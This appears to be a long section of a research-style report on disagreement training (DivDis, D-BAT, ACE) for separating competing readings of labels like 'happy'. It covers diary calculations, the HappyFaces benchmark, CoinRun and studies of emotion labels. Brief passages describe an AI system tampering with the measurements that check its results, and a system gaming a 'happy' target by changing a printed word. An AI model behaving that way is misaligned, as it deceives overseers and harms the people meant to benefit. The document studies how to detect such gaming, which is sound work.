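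D-BAT's loss behaves more abruptly, at least in theory. At any mix rate below 100%, some unlabeled points lie where both rules give the same answer. If the classifiers are fully confident, the penalty for agreeing on such a point is the negative logarithm of zero, which is infinite. The second classifier therefore does best by reversing the first one everywhere, even on the labelled points, however small the weight on the penalty. In the experiments, which used a limited sample of points and less confident classifiers, the line turned gradually. When Benoit and colleagues used a small neural network in place of the lines, D-BAT's loss still made the network misclassify labelled points at mix rates of 75% and 50%.

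The proof covers only classifiers trained in sequence. In a separate experiment, ordinary DivDis, which trains its heads together, found both rules when they disagreed on 50% of the unlabeled examples but missed the intended one when they disagreed on 100%.

Benoit and colleagues then tested images that join a digit with a vehicle or an item of clothing. They varied how often the unlabeled images broke the pairing found in the labeled data, and scored the better of the two heads. D-BAT again did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance, because the heads can't disagree on images that all keep the pairing. Neither choosing the best penalty weight for each mix rate nor adding heads removed the pattern.

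The effect was much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the label was hair colour and gender predicted it perfectly in the labelled data. These are average accuracies:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method is still most accurate at the mix rate the theory predicts, but it loses less than two points at the other method's best rate. Average accuracy can hide poor results on a small group, such as blond men, so the true loss may be larger. Even so, the 30-point drop seems to be at the upper end of the range, because it comes from a small network trained on images that researchers made by combining two unrelated pictures.

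Benoit and colleagues suggest two remedies. An engineer could weight the two losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collect unlabeled data with a chosen mix rate. Lee and colleagues took the second approach with their chest X-rays, but it requires knowing the competing readings in advance.

### The diaries when one entry in ten is a conflict case

The earlier diary calculations used a mix rate of 50%. Suppose instead that, of 100 unlabeled entries, 45 report both pleasant feelings and a life as wanted, 45 report neither, 5 report only pleasant feelings and 5 report only a life as wanted. The mix rate is then 10%.

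A feelings head and a life-as-wanted head give the same answer on 90 of these entries. The mutual information between them is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

At a mix rate of 50% it was zero. DivDis would now penalise the pair of heads a person would want to see.

Among the four readings in the original diary table, this pair still has the lowest mutual information, followed by "both" and "either" at 0.427 nats. But a network could learn many rules besides these four. Suppose that in the psychologist's collection every happy entry mentions other people and no unhappy entry does, while in the new diaries such mentions are independent of feelings. A head that detects feelings and a head that detects mentions of other people then have zero mutual information. DivDis's loss is lower for these two heads, so neither head learns the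 life-as-wanted reading.

The heads could also reach zero without any new feature. They would need to differ on 50 entries, but only 10 are conflict cases, so one head would have to answer wrongly on 40 entries where all sensible readings agree. The labelled data discourages this, but a network that can tell the two collections apart could still do it.

For D-BAT, suppose that both heads give 95% probability to their own answers. On a conflict case, the chance that they would give different answers is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and the penalty is 0.10. On any other entry the chance is only 0.095 and the penalty is 2.35. The average over the 100 entries is

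$$0.1 \times 0.10 + 0.9 \times 2.35 = 2.13.$$

A second head that reversed the first on every entry would lower the average penalty to 0.10. The desired pair would also average 0.10 if every entry were a conflict case. A second head that gave 50% to every entry would average 0.69, so at this mix rate D-BAT even rewards doubt about diaries that are plainly happy. A smaller penalty weight reduces this problem, but it also weakens the pressure to disagree on the ten conflict cases.

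The next table gives both penalties for the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head at five mix rates, with the two kinds of conflict case equally common at each rate. The heads are fully confident in the DivDis column and 95% confident in the D-BAT column.

| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information (nats) | D-BAT: agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.368 | 2.13 |
| 25% | 0.131 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.23 |
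| 75% | 0.131 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.10 |

These figures are calculations for invented diaries. They show which pairs of heads each loss favours, but a real network may not reach the lowest loss.

### Choosing where the heads should disagree

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed mix rate with a lower bound. The user only has to state that at least a certain share of the unlabeled inputs, say 10%, are conflict cases. ACE then picks out the inputs that look most like conflict cases and trains the heads to disagree only on those.

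Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the two heads give to "happy" for an entry. The heads can disagree in two ways. The chance that the first answers "not happy" and the second "happy" is $(1-q_1)\,q_2$, and the chance of the reverse is $q_1(1-q_2)$. Each training step then proceeds as follows:

1. The program computes both chances for every unlabeled entry in the batch.
2. For each way of disagreeing, it ranks the entries and selects the top $k$. If the lower bound for that direction is 5% and the batch has 100 entries, $k$ is 5.
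3. It gives each selected entry a pair of pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the program treats as if a person had supplied them. An entry selected for the first way of disagreeing gets "not happy" for the first head and "happy" for the second.
4. It adds the cross-entropy on these pseudo-labels to the cross-entropy on the real labels and adjusts the network.

In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use for their proofs, the disagreement part of the loss for $N$ unlabeled entries is

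$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m_i^{01}\ln\big((1-q_1)\,q_2\big) + m_i^{10}\ln\big(q_1(1-q_2)\big)\Big].$$

The probabilities are for entry $i$. The number $m_i^{01}$ is 1 if the entry is among the $k$ selected for the first way of disagreeing and 0 otherwise, and $m_i^{10}$ is defined the same way for the second.

Suppose that early in training both heads rely mostly on feelings, but the second has learned a little about whether people's lives are going as they want. For the new parent's entry, the first head gives "happy" 20% and the second gives it 40%. The chance of "not happy" from the first and "happy" from the second is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. For an entry where everything is going well, the heads give "happy" 95% and 90%, so the same chance is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The new parent's entry ranks higher. If ACE selects it, the loss is −ln 0.32 = 1.14, and training mainly raises the second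 head's 40%. Once each head gives 95% to its own pseudo-label, the loss is 0.10. If ACE does not select the other entry, it adds no loss, so the heads can still agree on it.

Training a model on its own guesses in this way is called self-training, and its known weakness is that early mistakes can reinforce themselves. If the program first selects entries with odd formatting, the heads learn to disagree about formatting, and the next selection contains more of the same. To reduce this risk, Daniels and colleagues start the lower bound at zero and raise it by the same amount after each pass through the data, so the heads begin with the few entries that look most like conflict cases. In their experiments, this schedule greatly improved a version with a lower bound of 50% when the true mix rate was low, but it made only a modest difference to a version with a bound of 10%.

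The balance between the two kinds of conflict case also matters. In the photographs of celebrities, one kind made up 49% of the unlabeled images and the other 1%. A rule that selected equal numbers of each would soon run out of the rarer kind. Daniels and colleagues used separate losses for the two directions on their three balanced datasets and a combined loss on their three unbalanced ones, and found that this choice had a large effect on accuracy. The diaries could be unbalanced too, since new parents might easily outnumber people who enjoy a life they never wanted.

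### When the desired pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues compare the three methods using an idea from statistics, the proper scoring rule. Here, a disagreement loss is proper if the desired pair of readings gives the lowest possible loss. A network that perfectly minimised an improper loss would end up with some other pair.

They prove that D-BAT's loss is proper only at a mix rate of 100%. For DivDis, let $a$ be the share of unlabeled entries that the first reading labels "happy" and $b$ the share that the second labels "happy". The loss is proper only when the mix rate equals

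$$r^* = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,b.$$

The rate $r^*$ is how often two readings with those shares would differ if they were independent. If the two readings agree on "happy" for a share $c$ of the entries, the mix rate is $a + b - 2c$. The formula for $r^*$ expands to $a + b - 2ab$. The two rates are equal exactly when $c = ab$, which is the definition of independence for yes-or-no answers.

With $a = b = 0.5$, as in the diary examples so far, $r^*$ is 50%. In a cheerful population, where each reading labels 95% of entries "happy", it is 9.5%. DivDis's mutual information term would then suit diaries with few conflict cases. The engineer would also have to change the separate term that keeps each head's share of "happy" answers close to a chosen value. If that value stayed at 50%, each head would incur a penalty of 0.49 for answering "happy" 95% of the time.

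Class balance may also explain why Benoit and colleagues saw such small drops on the celebrity photographs. Daniels and colleagues calculated $r^*$ for their own version of the hair-and-gender task. It was 40% at a mix rate of 10%, 75% at a mix rate of 75%, and 96% at a mix rate of 100%. On that dataset, a mix rate of 100% is nearly ideal for DivDis.

ACE's loss is proper whenever the lower bound for each way of disagreeing is no higher than the true share of entries that conflict in that way. If the bound is low enough, a fully confident version of the desired pair ranks true conflict cases first, and every selected entry adds −ln 1 = 0 to the loss. If the bound is too high, the program has to select some entries on which the two readings agree, which adds a loss to the desired pair that some other pair might avoid. All three proofs cover only two readings.

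Properness is a weak guarantee, as Daniels and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary training is also proper because the desired pair fits the labels perfectly, but two copies of the feelings head fit them equally well. ACE rules out the copies, but it doesn't single out the desired pair. In the diaries with a 10% mix rate, suppose that ACE selects 5% of entries for each way of disagreeing. The feelings and life-as-wanted heads can reach zero loss, but so can the feelings head and the head that detects mentions of other people, because those two conflict on half of the entries. DivDis would favour the second pair, whereas the result under ACE depends on simplicity bias and the other details of training.

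The combined readings "both" and "either" conflict on the same ten entries as the desired pair, but each time "both" gives "not happy" and "either" gives "happy". They can therefore reach zero loss if the user sets only a total of ten conflicts, but not if ACE requires five in each direction.

### How ACE performed

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, with lower bounds of 10% and 50%, to DivDis and D-BAT on six datasets. They used mix rates of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% and ran each experiment three times. Three datasets were artificial: points on a plane, digits joined to clothing, and digits joined to vehicles. The other three were the birds on land or water, the celebrity photographs, and the sentence pairs in which words such as "never" go with contradiction. In all six, the two competing features were completely correlated in the labelled data.

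Their main score measures how well the two heads together recover both planted features. Most earlier tests counted only the feature the researchers called correct. The newer score suits "happy" better, because a head that tracks feelings is not wrong if people do use the word that way.

ACE beat the earlier methods when its lower bound was true and fairly close to the actual mix rate, so a very cautious bound is safe in theory but loses some of ACE's advantage in practice. DivDis and D-BAT lost accuracy at mix rates where their losses are not proper. On the three more realistic datasets, ACE with a 50% bound had roughly the best worst-group accuracy across mix rates. The proof doesn't predict this, because a 50% bound is false when only 10% or 25% of inputs are conflict cases. A likely reason is the gradual schedule, which helped this version most at low mix rates.

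Oddly, DivDis recovered the shortcut less well than the intended feature on the bird and celebrity datasets, although ordinary training learns the shortcut more readily. If the same happened with diaries, one head might capture whether lives are going as wanted while the other captured the feelings reading only roughly.

ACE probably benefited from the four tight clusters that Daniels and colleagues used in place of the evenly spread points of the original plane task. Self-training generally relies on inputs forming separate clusters, each containing a single class. Pictures of cars and trucks come close to this. Diary entries range from misery to delight with no obvious gap, and a life can go partly as someone wanted. ACE may therefore pick out conflict cases less reliably in real diaries, though these experiments did not test this.

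Daniels and colleagues also tried the original Waterbirds photographs. The background matches the type of bird in about 95% of the labelled images, so the labelled data contains a few conflict cases. All methods received only the bird labels, and the table gives their accuracy on test images.

| Method | Bird type, average | Background, average | Bird type, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, lower bound 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |
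| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, lower bound 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |

ACE's clearest gain is in the background column. With a bound of 50%, which is about the true mix rate here, it recovered the second reading almost as well as the first. Its lead over DivDis in the worst group is small compared with the variation between runs. With a bound of 10%, ACE barely beat ordinary training in the worst group.

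Part of ACE's lead may reflect how hard the rival methods are to tune without labelled examples from the new data. The original researchers tuned their methods with such examples, and Daniels and colleagues deliberately did not. Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0% in the worst group for DivDis on the same photographs, even when they tuned it on average accuracy alone. Pagliardini and colleagues had reported an average of 88.7% for D-BAT, and had found a penalty weight of 0.0001 best for these birds, while Daniels and colleagues used 0.15. Being easier to tune without labels is still a practical advantage for ACE, because someone looking for unknown readings has no labels to tune with.

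In a second version of the test, one head learned from bird labels and the other from background labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and background accuracy reached about 90% or more for all the disagreement methods. Daniels and colleagues suggest that D-BAT gained so much because its first head learned a cleaner version of the background feature, which gave the second head a clearer signal to disagree with. A psychologist could similarly mark each diary separately for feelings and for life as wanted. This would help only if the labelled diaries included some conflict cases, because under complete correlation the two sets of marks would be identical.

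The study's funders included Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded to develop this kind of method. All its experiments trained exactly two heads.

### Estimating the mix rate

ACE needs a lower bound that is true and fairly close to the actual mix rate, so Daniels and colleagues looked for a way to estimate one without labels. They run ACE with different bounds and record the validation loss, the loss on examples held out from training. The loss should stay low while the bound is below the actual mix rate. Once the bound exceeds that rate, ACE has to force disagreement on inputs where the two readings agree, and the loss should rise. The best bound is the highest one that keeps the loss low.

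In the diaries with a 10% mix rate, suppose the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head are each 95% confident. With a lower bound of 10%, every selected entry is a true conflict case and has a loss of 0.10. With a bound of 20%, the heads agree on half of the selected entries, and each of these has a loss of −ln(0.95 × 0.05) = 3.05. The average loss per selected entry rises to 1.57. Averaging over the selected entries makes the figures comparable, because selecting more entries doesn't by itself raise the average.

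In tests on four image datasets, the validation loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate for the artificial images and a moderate one for the birds and the celebrities. Daniels and colleagues chose the highest bound whose loss fell within the best fifth of the results. They call this threshold ad hoc. They set it knowing the true mix rates and the test results, and they don't know whether it would work on other data. The search also takes many training runs.

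The same validation loss, which combines the losses on held-out labeled and unlabeled examples, can also help in choosing other settings, such as the penalty weight. For ACE, a lower validation loss correlated almost perfectly with higher test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate. The loss on labeled examples alone was a poor guide for ACE, because lower values tended to go with lower test accuracy. A psychologist who chose between trained versions of ACE by how well they fitted the marked diaries could therefore end up with a worse one.

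Even a reliable estimate would describe only the pair of readings that ACE had found. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads can disagree on the basis of unrelated features while still fitting the labels. In the invented diaries, feelings and life as wanted conflict in 10% of entries, while feelings and mentions of other people conflict in 50%. If ACE learned the second pair, the validation loss could stay low up to a bound of 50%, and the rule of taking the highest such bound would select 50%. This calculation, which no experiment here has tested, implies that the search could favour readings that conflict often over the rarer conflicts that matter to someone like the new parent.

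## What happened when these methods were tried on the label "happy"?

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a collection of photographs for testing whether a program can find two readings of "happy". Each photograph shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it, so "happy" could refer to either the expression or the word. HappyFaces appears to be the only published test of disagreement training on this label.

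The company's announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, describes a set of labeled photographs in which every smiling face appears with the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face with "SAD". An unlabeled set also includes smiling faces with "SAD" and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY". A program must produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told which combination each unlabeled photograph contains. It is scored on a separate set with equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word.

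An ordinary network shown an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" might well answer "happy", because the word is more prominent than the expression. If the engineers wanted to recognise emotions, this would be a dangerous mistake, because a system built to make people happy could then meet its target by changing the word and leaving the person miserable. If they wanted to read the text, "happy" would be correct. The labelled photographs fit both aims, so Aligned AI wants the program to keep both readings and have a person choose the right one.

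### Why 0.75 is the score to beat

HappyFaces has two scores. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test photographs right. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, measured as the area under the performance curve and normalised so that a perfect method scores 1. Methods that need few conflict cases do better on both scores, and Aligned AI eventually wants a method that needs only one.

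According to the announcement, even mostly random behaviour can reach an accuracy of 0.75. In half the test photographs, the expression and the word match, and any classifier that has learned the labelled set should get these right. In the other half they conflict, and random guessing is right half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Two heads that always agree also average 0.75 if they get the matching photographs right, whatever feature they use. In a conflict case the two tasks have opposite correct answers, so a shared answer is right for exactly one task. The next table gives calculated scores for several pairs of heads that fit the labelled photographs perfectly. "Both" means "happy only if the face is smiling and the word is HAPPY", and "either" means "happy if at least one is true".

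| First head | Second head | First head's accuracy on expressions | Second head's accuracy on words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Word | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Coin flip in conflict cases | Coin flip in conflict cases | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| "Both" | "Either" | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Expression | "Both" | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Expression | Word | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row matters to anyone who thinks "happy" has a combined reading. Two heads that learned the combined readings perfectly would score no better than chance, because the benchmark counts only the two single-feature readings as correct.

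### The published results

Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own method, "extrapolate", and with a variant of extrapolate tuned for low mix rates. The best accuracy was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and the best average over mix rates from 0% to 30% was 0.903. An accuracy of 0.925 means the classifiers were right on 85% of the conflict cases, if they got every matching photograph right.

The average of 0.903 is better than it may look because at a mix rate of 0% the unlabeled photographs contain no conflict cases, so a method has little to help it score above 0.75. A method whose score rose steadily from 0.75 at 0% to 0.925 at 10%, and then stayed level, would average 0.896.

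The mix rates put DivDis at a disadvantage because they stop at 30%, well short of the 50% that suits it. These scores therefore can't show which method is better when conflicts are common.

Aligned AI had not published the details of extrapolate, so outsiders couldn't tell what had produced the result. A year later, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues still described ACE as proprietary in *CoinRun* (2023). ACE probably grew out of extrapolate, since it came from the same company and is also designed for low mix rates. Even so, the 0.925 is not a score for the version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues published in 2025.

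### Smiles against coloured bars

Aligned AI also tried ACE on faces with a coloured bar instead of a word. In the labelled photographs, smiling faces had a red bar under them and frowning faces had a blue one. The colour can be detected from any patch of the bar, whereas detecting a smile depends on the shape of several parts of the face. Simplicity bias should therefore lead an ordinary network to learn the colour and ignore the expression. The company reported that ACE still separated expression from colour, but gave no accuracy figure or mix rate.

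This suggests that a very easy feature doesn't always prevent a classifier from learning a harder one. But if the smiling faces had also been in brighter photographs, the second head might have learned brightness and missed the smile. Simplicity bias is the reason to suspect this, and a test with two planted features can't show whether it would happen.

### What the designers already knew

HappyFaces tests whether a method can separate two visible features, a smile and a printed word. That is a useful skill, but it is far from finding out what "happy" could mean, because neither feature is happiness. People smile for cameras even when they are miserable, and how closely smiles track felt emotion is a separate empirical question. The meaning of "happy" also plays no part in training. The program receives one of two labels for each photograph, and calling them "A" and "B" would change nothing.

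The designers also knew that there were two features and where they were. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader asked what would stop people from cropping the photographs and training one classifier on the face at the top and another on the word at the bottom. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it relies on a person knowing what the features are. Nobody could crop a diary this way, because in a sentence like "She's finally here and I couldn't be happier", the same words describe both a pleasant feeling and a life going as wanted.

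A commenter named Koen made a broader objection. He thought the task looked less like coping with unfamiliar data than like clustering, which means sorting unlabelled items into groups by resemblance. He described a simple solution:

1. Sort the unlabeled photographs into four clusters.
2. Use the labelled photographs to find the cluster of smiling faces marked "HAPPY" and the cluster of unsmiling faces marked "SAD".
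3. Add one of the two remaining clusters to the happy side and the other to the sad side. This gives one classifier.
4. Swap those two clusters to get the other classifier.

Koen did not expect plain clustering to win, because its first step ignores the labels. A better program would use semi-supervised clustering, in which the labelled photographs help show what two of the four clusters look like. He added that if plain clustering did badly on HappyFaces, that could suggest two classifiers were too few to prepare for every way a concept might split. The photographs might group more naturally by something other than expressions and words, and a program couldn't determine in advance which grouping mattered.

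Although he didn't mention it, his procedure makes all four readings available, while two heads can show at most two. Someone who has the four clusters can also put the remaining two on the sad side, which gives "both", or on the happy side, which gives "either".

Aligned AI replied to a different remark of Koen's, that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include plenty of knowledge about the problem, even if that would count as cheating on a benchmark. The company agreed that engineers should have such knowledge. It described HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool that would help them by detecting and correcting unexpected splits in a concept after a system is in use. Koen called this a good way to frame it, but nobody in the discussion answered his point about clustering.

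Later work on ACE supports part of that point, because the version Daniels and colleagues published also relies on gaps between clusters. That suits HappyFaces, where each photograph has either "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In real diaries, entries about work and entries about children might form much clearer groups than entries by satisfied and dissatisfied people, so clustering would find real groups that might have little to do with welfare.

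### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published another score on HappyFaces since 2022, or to have tried disagreement training on any other set of emotion labels, although a small experiment could have escaped notice. The six datasets in Daniels and colleagues' main comparison include neither HappyFaces nor any other emotion dataset. Lee and colleagues used smiles in one of their celebrity tests, but as the misleading cue for the label "attractive".

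HappyFaces inspired a public contest in France, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), which used age instead of expression. It provided 20,000 labeled photographs in which the word "old" or "young" always matched the face, and about 70,000 unlabeled ones in which it matched only half the time. The contest scored entries on how accurately they classified age in the unlabeled photographs.

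DivDis did poorly on this task even though the mix rate was 50%, which should suit it. It reached 64% accuracy after training on a subset of the data. A classifier that used only the word would score 50%, and one that got the matching photographs right and guessed at random on the rest would score 75%. If DivDis got every matching photograph right, its classifier followed the word in 72% of the conflict cases. On a practice set with hair colour instead of age, DivDis reached 97%. EffiSciences describe hair colour as much simpler to classify, so the gap suggests that success depends heavily on how easy the second feature is to detect. Training on only part of the age data may also have lowered the 64% score.

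Aligned AI next worked on other tasks. Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun, a video game in which a program controls a character and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. ACE then received images, without rewards, from 50 levels with the coin in random places, and produced both goals as candidates. The table shows how often each program collected the coin in 50,000 new levels.

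| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one piece of human feedback on which goal was right | 71.7% |

The third row shows a possible use for two readings when nobody is available to choose between them, which is to look for actions that do well on both. This worked fairly well in the game because a character can usually fetch the coin and still go right. For "happy", it would help less when improving a person's feelings meant giving up something they wanted.

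Daniels and colleagues also ran a test on measurement tampering detection, which resembles a welfare problem more closely than hair colour does. In this task, several measurements are used to check whether an AI system's actions had a good result. The label "good result" could mean either that the result was good or that every measurement indicated it was. The two readings agree in the trusted examples, but elsewhere the AI system may have tampered with the measurements. A happiness survey has a similar weakness, since someone could raise the scores by pressuring respondents.

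About 10% of the examples outside the trusted set were fakes of this kind. The score was the chance that a method ranks a real good result above a fake one. On a dataset about guarding a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for signs of tampering. On a dataset of generated stories, it fell short of that method but clearly beat simpler ones and DivDis. The researchers knew that the measurements could look good when the result was bad, but never the reverse, so they trained ACE's heads to disagree in only that direction. A search for readings of "happy" would not have this advantage.

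*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* is the closest recent work on subjective labels for text, and it starts from disagreements among annotators. None of its four datasets has emotion labels; they cover misogyny in Arabic posts, abuse in conversations, hate speech about Brexit, and offensive posts on several topics.

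## Which readings do real affect and welfare labels carry, and does any data separate them?

Outside planted tests such as HappyFaces, people assign labels like "happy" and "better off", and what a label means depends partly on what they could observe. A stranger looking at a photograph can see a smile, but only the person in it knows how they felt.

| Label | Who assigns it | What they go on | Readings it leaves open |
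|---|---|---|---|
| A face is "happy" | An observer | A photograph or video | Is smiling; looks happy to others; feels happy |
| A text is "joyful" | A reader | The words | Sounds joyful; the writer meant to express joy; the writer felt joy |
| "I feel good" | The person | Present feelings, or a memory of them | Feels good now; remembers feeling good; doesn't feel bad |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | The person | Reflection on their life | Judges that life is going well; is getting what they want; has a good life by outside standards |
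| One person or outcome is "better off" | Usually an observer | A description or video of both | More pleasure; more satisfaction or more fulfilled wants; more of what is objectively good |

Psychologists and computer scientists have compared some of these readings on the same people or the same texts. Their results give a first idea of how often the readings conflict in real data. The diary calculations used an assumed frequency.

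### Observers judging faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes two field studies of people who had just won a judo match, which should make them happy. Researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips, and which people often treat as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

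If all 174 winners were happy, a classifier that followed Duchenne smiles would have mislabelled 141 of them, or 81%. That would be a very high mix rate, but every conflict case would be a happy winner without a Duchenne smile. The opposite conflict also occurs, because people can produce the smile when they aren't happy and often use it to show friendliness or submission. Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens, since most studies don't report how frequently an expression appears without its emotion.

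*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled studies of happiness and five other emotions. On a scale where 1 would mean that the predicted expression always came with the emotion, the average was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30 on average. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

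A published reply, *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analyses. It points out that the effects are larger than 76% of those that earlier meta-analyses found across personality and social psychology. It also argues that the effects would have been even larger if the main analysis of happiness had included studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different times.

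Much of this dispute is about what "reliably" means. An effect that is large by the standards of psychology can still be too weak for labelling, because at a correlation of 0.30 one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Both sides' figures imply that "smiles" and "feels happy" would give different labels for many ordinary faces.

Barrett and colleagues found that people who pose an emotion match the stereotyped expression more closely than people who are having the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that actors varied their faces a great deal for most of 13 emotions, but happiness was one of three that they portrayed with moderate consistency. An engineer could therefore use posed faces as labeled data and candid ones as unlabeled data. But if lighting and camera angle reveal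 which photographs are posed, the classifier's heads can disagree on the candid ones without learning anything about feelings, which is the shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues described.

Smiling is also a poor guide to which positive emotion a person feels. *More than just smiling* examined the expressions of 22 positive emotions and found that only eight had a distinctive expression that included a smile. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial expression.

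Even data that perfectly separated smiles from feelings would rely on what people say they feel. Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, in the brain or the rest of the body, that consistently identifies an emotion. For example, a person's skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same when they are angry.

### Readers judging text

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes four things that an emotion label on a text can describe: what the author felt, what the author expressed, what a reader thinks the author felt or expressed, and what the reader felt in response. Most datasets are meant to record the emotion the author expressed, but a reader usually supplies the label.

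*GoEmotions* (2020), a widely used example, contains 58,000 Reddit comments. Annotators labelled the emotions each writer had expressed, choosing among 27 emotions or "neutral". None of the 27 is satisfaction with life, so an annotator would have to fit the new parent's mixture of exhaustion and fulfilment into categories such as joy, love or sadness.

Three to five people labelled each comment. *GoEmotions* reports that at least two of them chose the same emotion for 94% of comments, but three or more for only 31%. The standard training, validation and test files hold 54,263 comments, about 94% of the total, so they seem to leave out the comments on which no two annotators agreed. Some of those were probably unclear, but others may have been conflict cases.

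Individual labels are more useful here than merged ones because a majority vote erases patterns of disagreement. Annotators who share a reading should disagree with the majority on similar comments. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports 82 annotators with an average of 2,371 comments each, which could be enough to look for such patterns.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how far readers' emotion labels differ from writers' own. The study collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. Six strangers and five language models released in 2024 or earlier then labelled each post. The study measured agreement using F1, which combines the share of a labeller's choices that match the author's with the share of the author's choices that the labeller found. A perfect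 score is 1.

| Who labelled the posts | Average F1 against the author |
|---|---|
| People who differed from the author on at least two of age group, gender and race | 0.28 |
| People who matched the author on all three | 0.32 |
| Language models, by majority vote | 0.40 |

Labellers best matched the author's own labels when the author used an explicit word such as "happy". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, which its author had marked with love, excitement and optimism. In many other poorly matched posts, the language sounded emotional but the author had chosen "neutral".

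Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, not what they had felt while writing them. These results therefore separate "the writer meant to express joy" from "a reader sees joy", but don't show how far either is from "the writer felt joy". Li and colleagues nevertheless present them as a test of whether outsiders can identify an author's private feelings.

Comparisons with self-reports show a similar gap. In customer service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found an agreement of only 0.21 between participants' reports of their emotions and outsiders' labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models trained on observers' labels could predict speakers' reports of their own emotions. On a scale where 1 is an exact match and about 0 is useless, the models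 scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the speaker felt and about 0 for how energised. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something personally important to them. Diaries are full of such topics, so observers may do better with diaries than with most text, though this is an argument by analogy.

*Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) may report the closest thing to simplicity bias on a real emotion label. Its model was trained only on labels that writers chose for their own posts on Vent, a social network. Readers later labelled some of the same posts, and their labels overlapped little with the writers' (F1 of about 0.15). The model still matched the readers' labels (F1 of 0.246) better than the writers' (about 0.18).

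One explanation is that a network can learn only what the words convey, and readers rely on the same words. Readers may also favour a few obvious emotions that are easier to match. Either way, an engineer who collected writers' own labels to capture their feelings could end up with a model of how posts sound to strangers.

*GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites earlier work in which annotators agreed more when they labelled from the reader's perspective. A team that chose its labelling instructions by how well annotators agreed would therefore also tend to choose the reader's perspective, even if it wanted the writer's.

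### People reporting their feelings and judging their lives

Surveys can ask the same person about two readings of "happy". Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey of Americans. Interviewers asked people whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and stress during much of the previous day. They also asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 ("the worst possible life for you") to 10 (the best). The correlations between the ladder and the measures of feeling were all below 0.31.

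A correlation can be turned into a mix rate. Suppose two yes-or-no readings each label a share $a$ of people "happy" and have a correlation of $r$. They agree on "happy" for a share $a^2 + r\,a(1-a)$ of people, so the share on which they differ is

$$m = 2a(1-a)(1-r).$$

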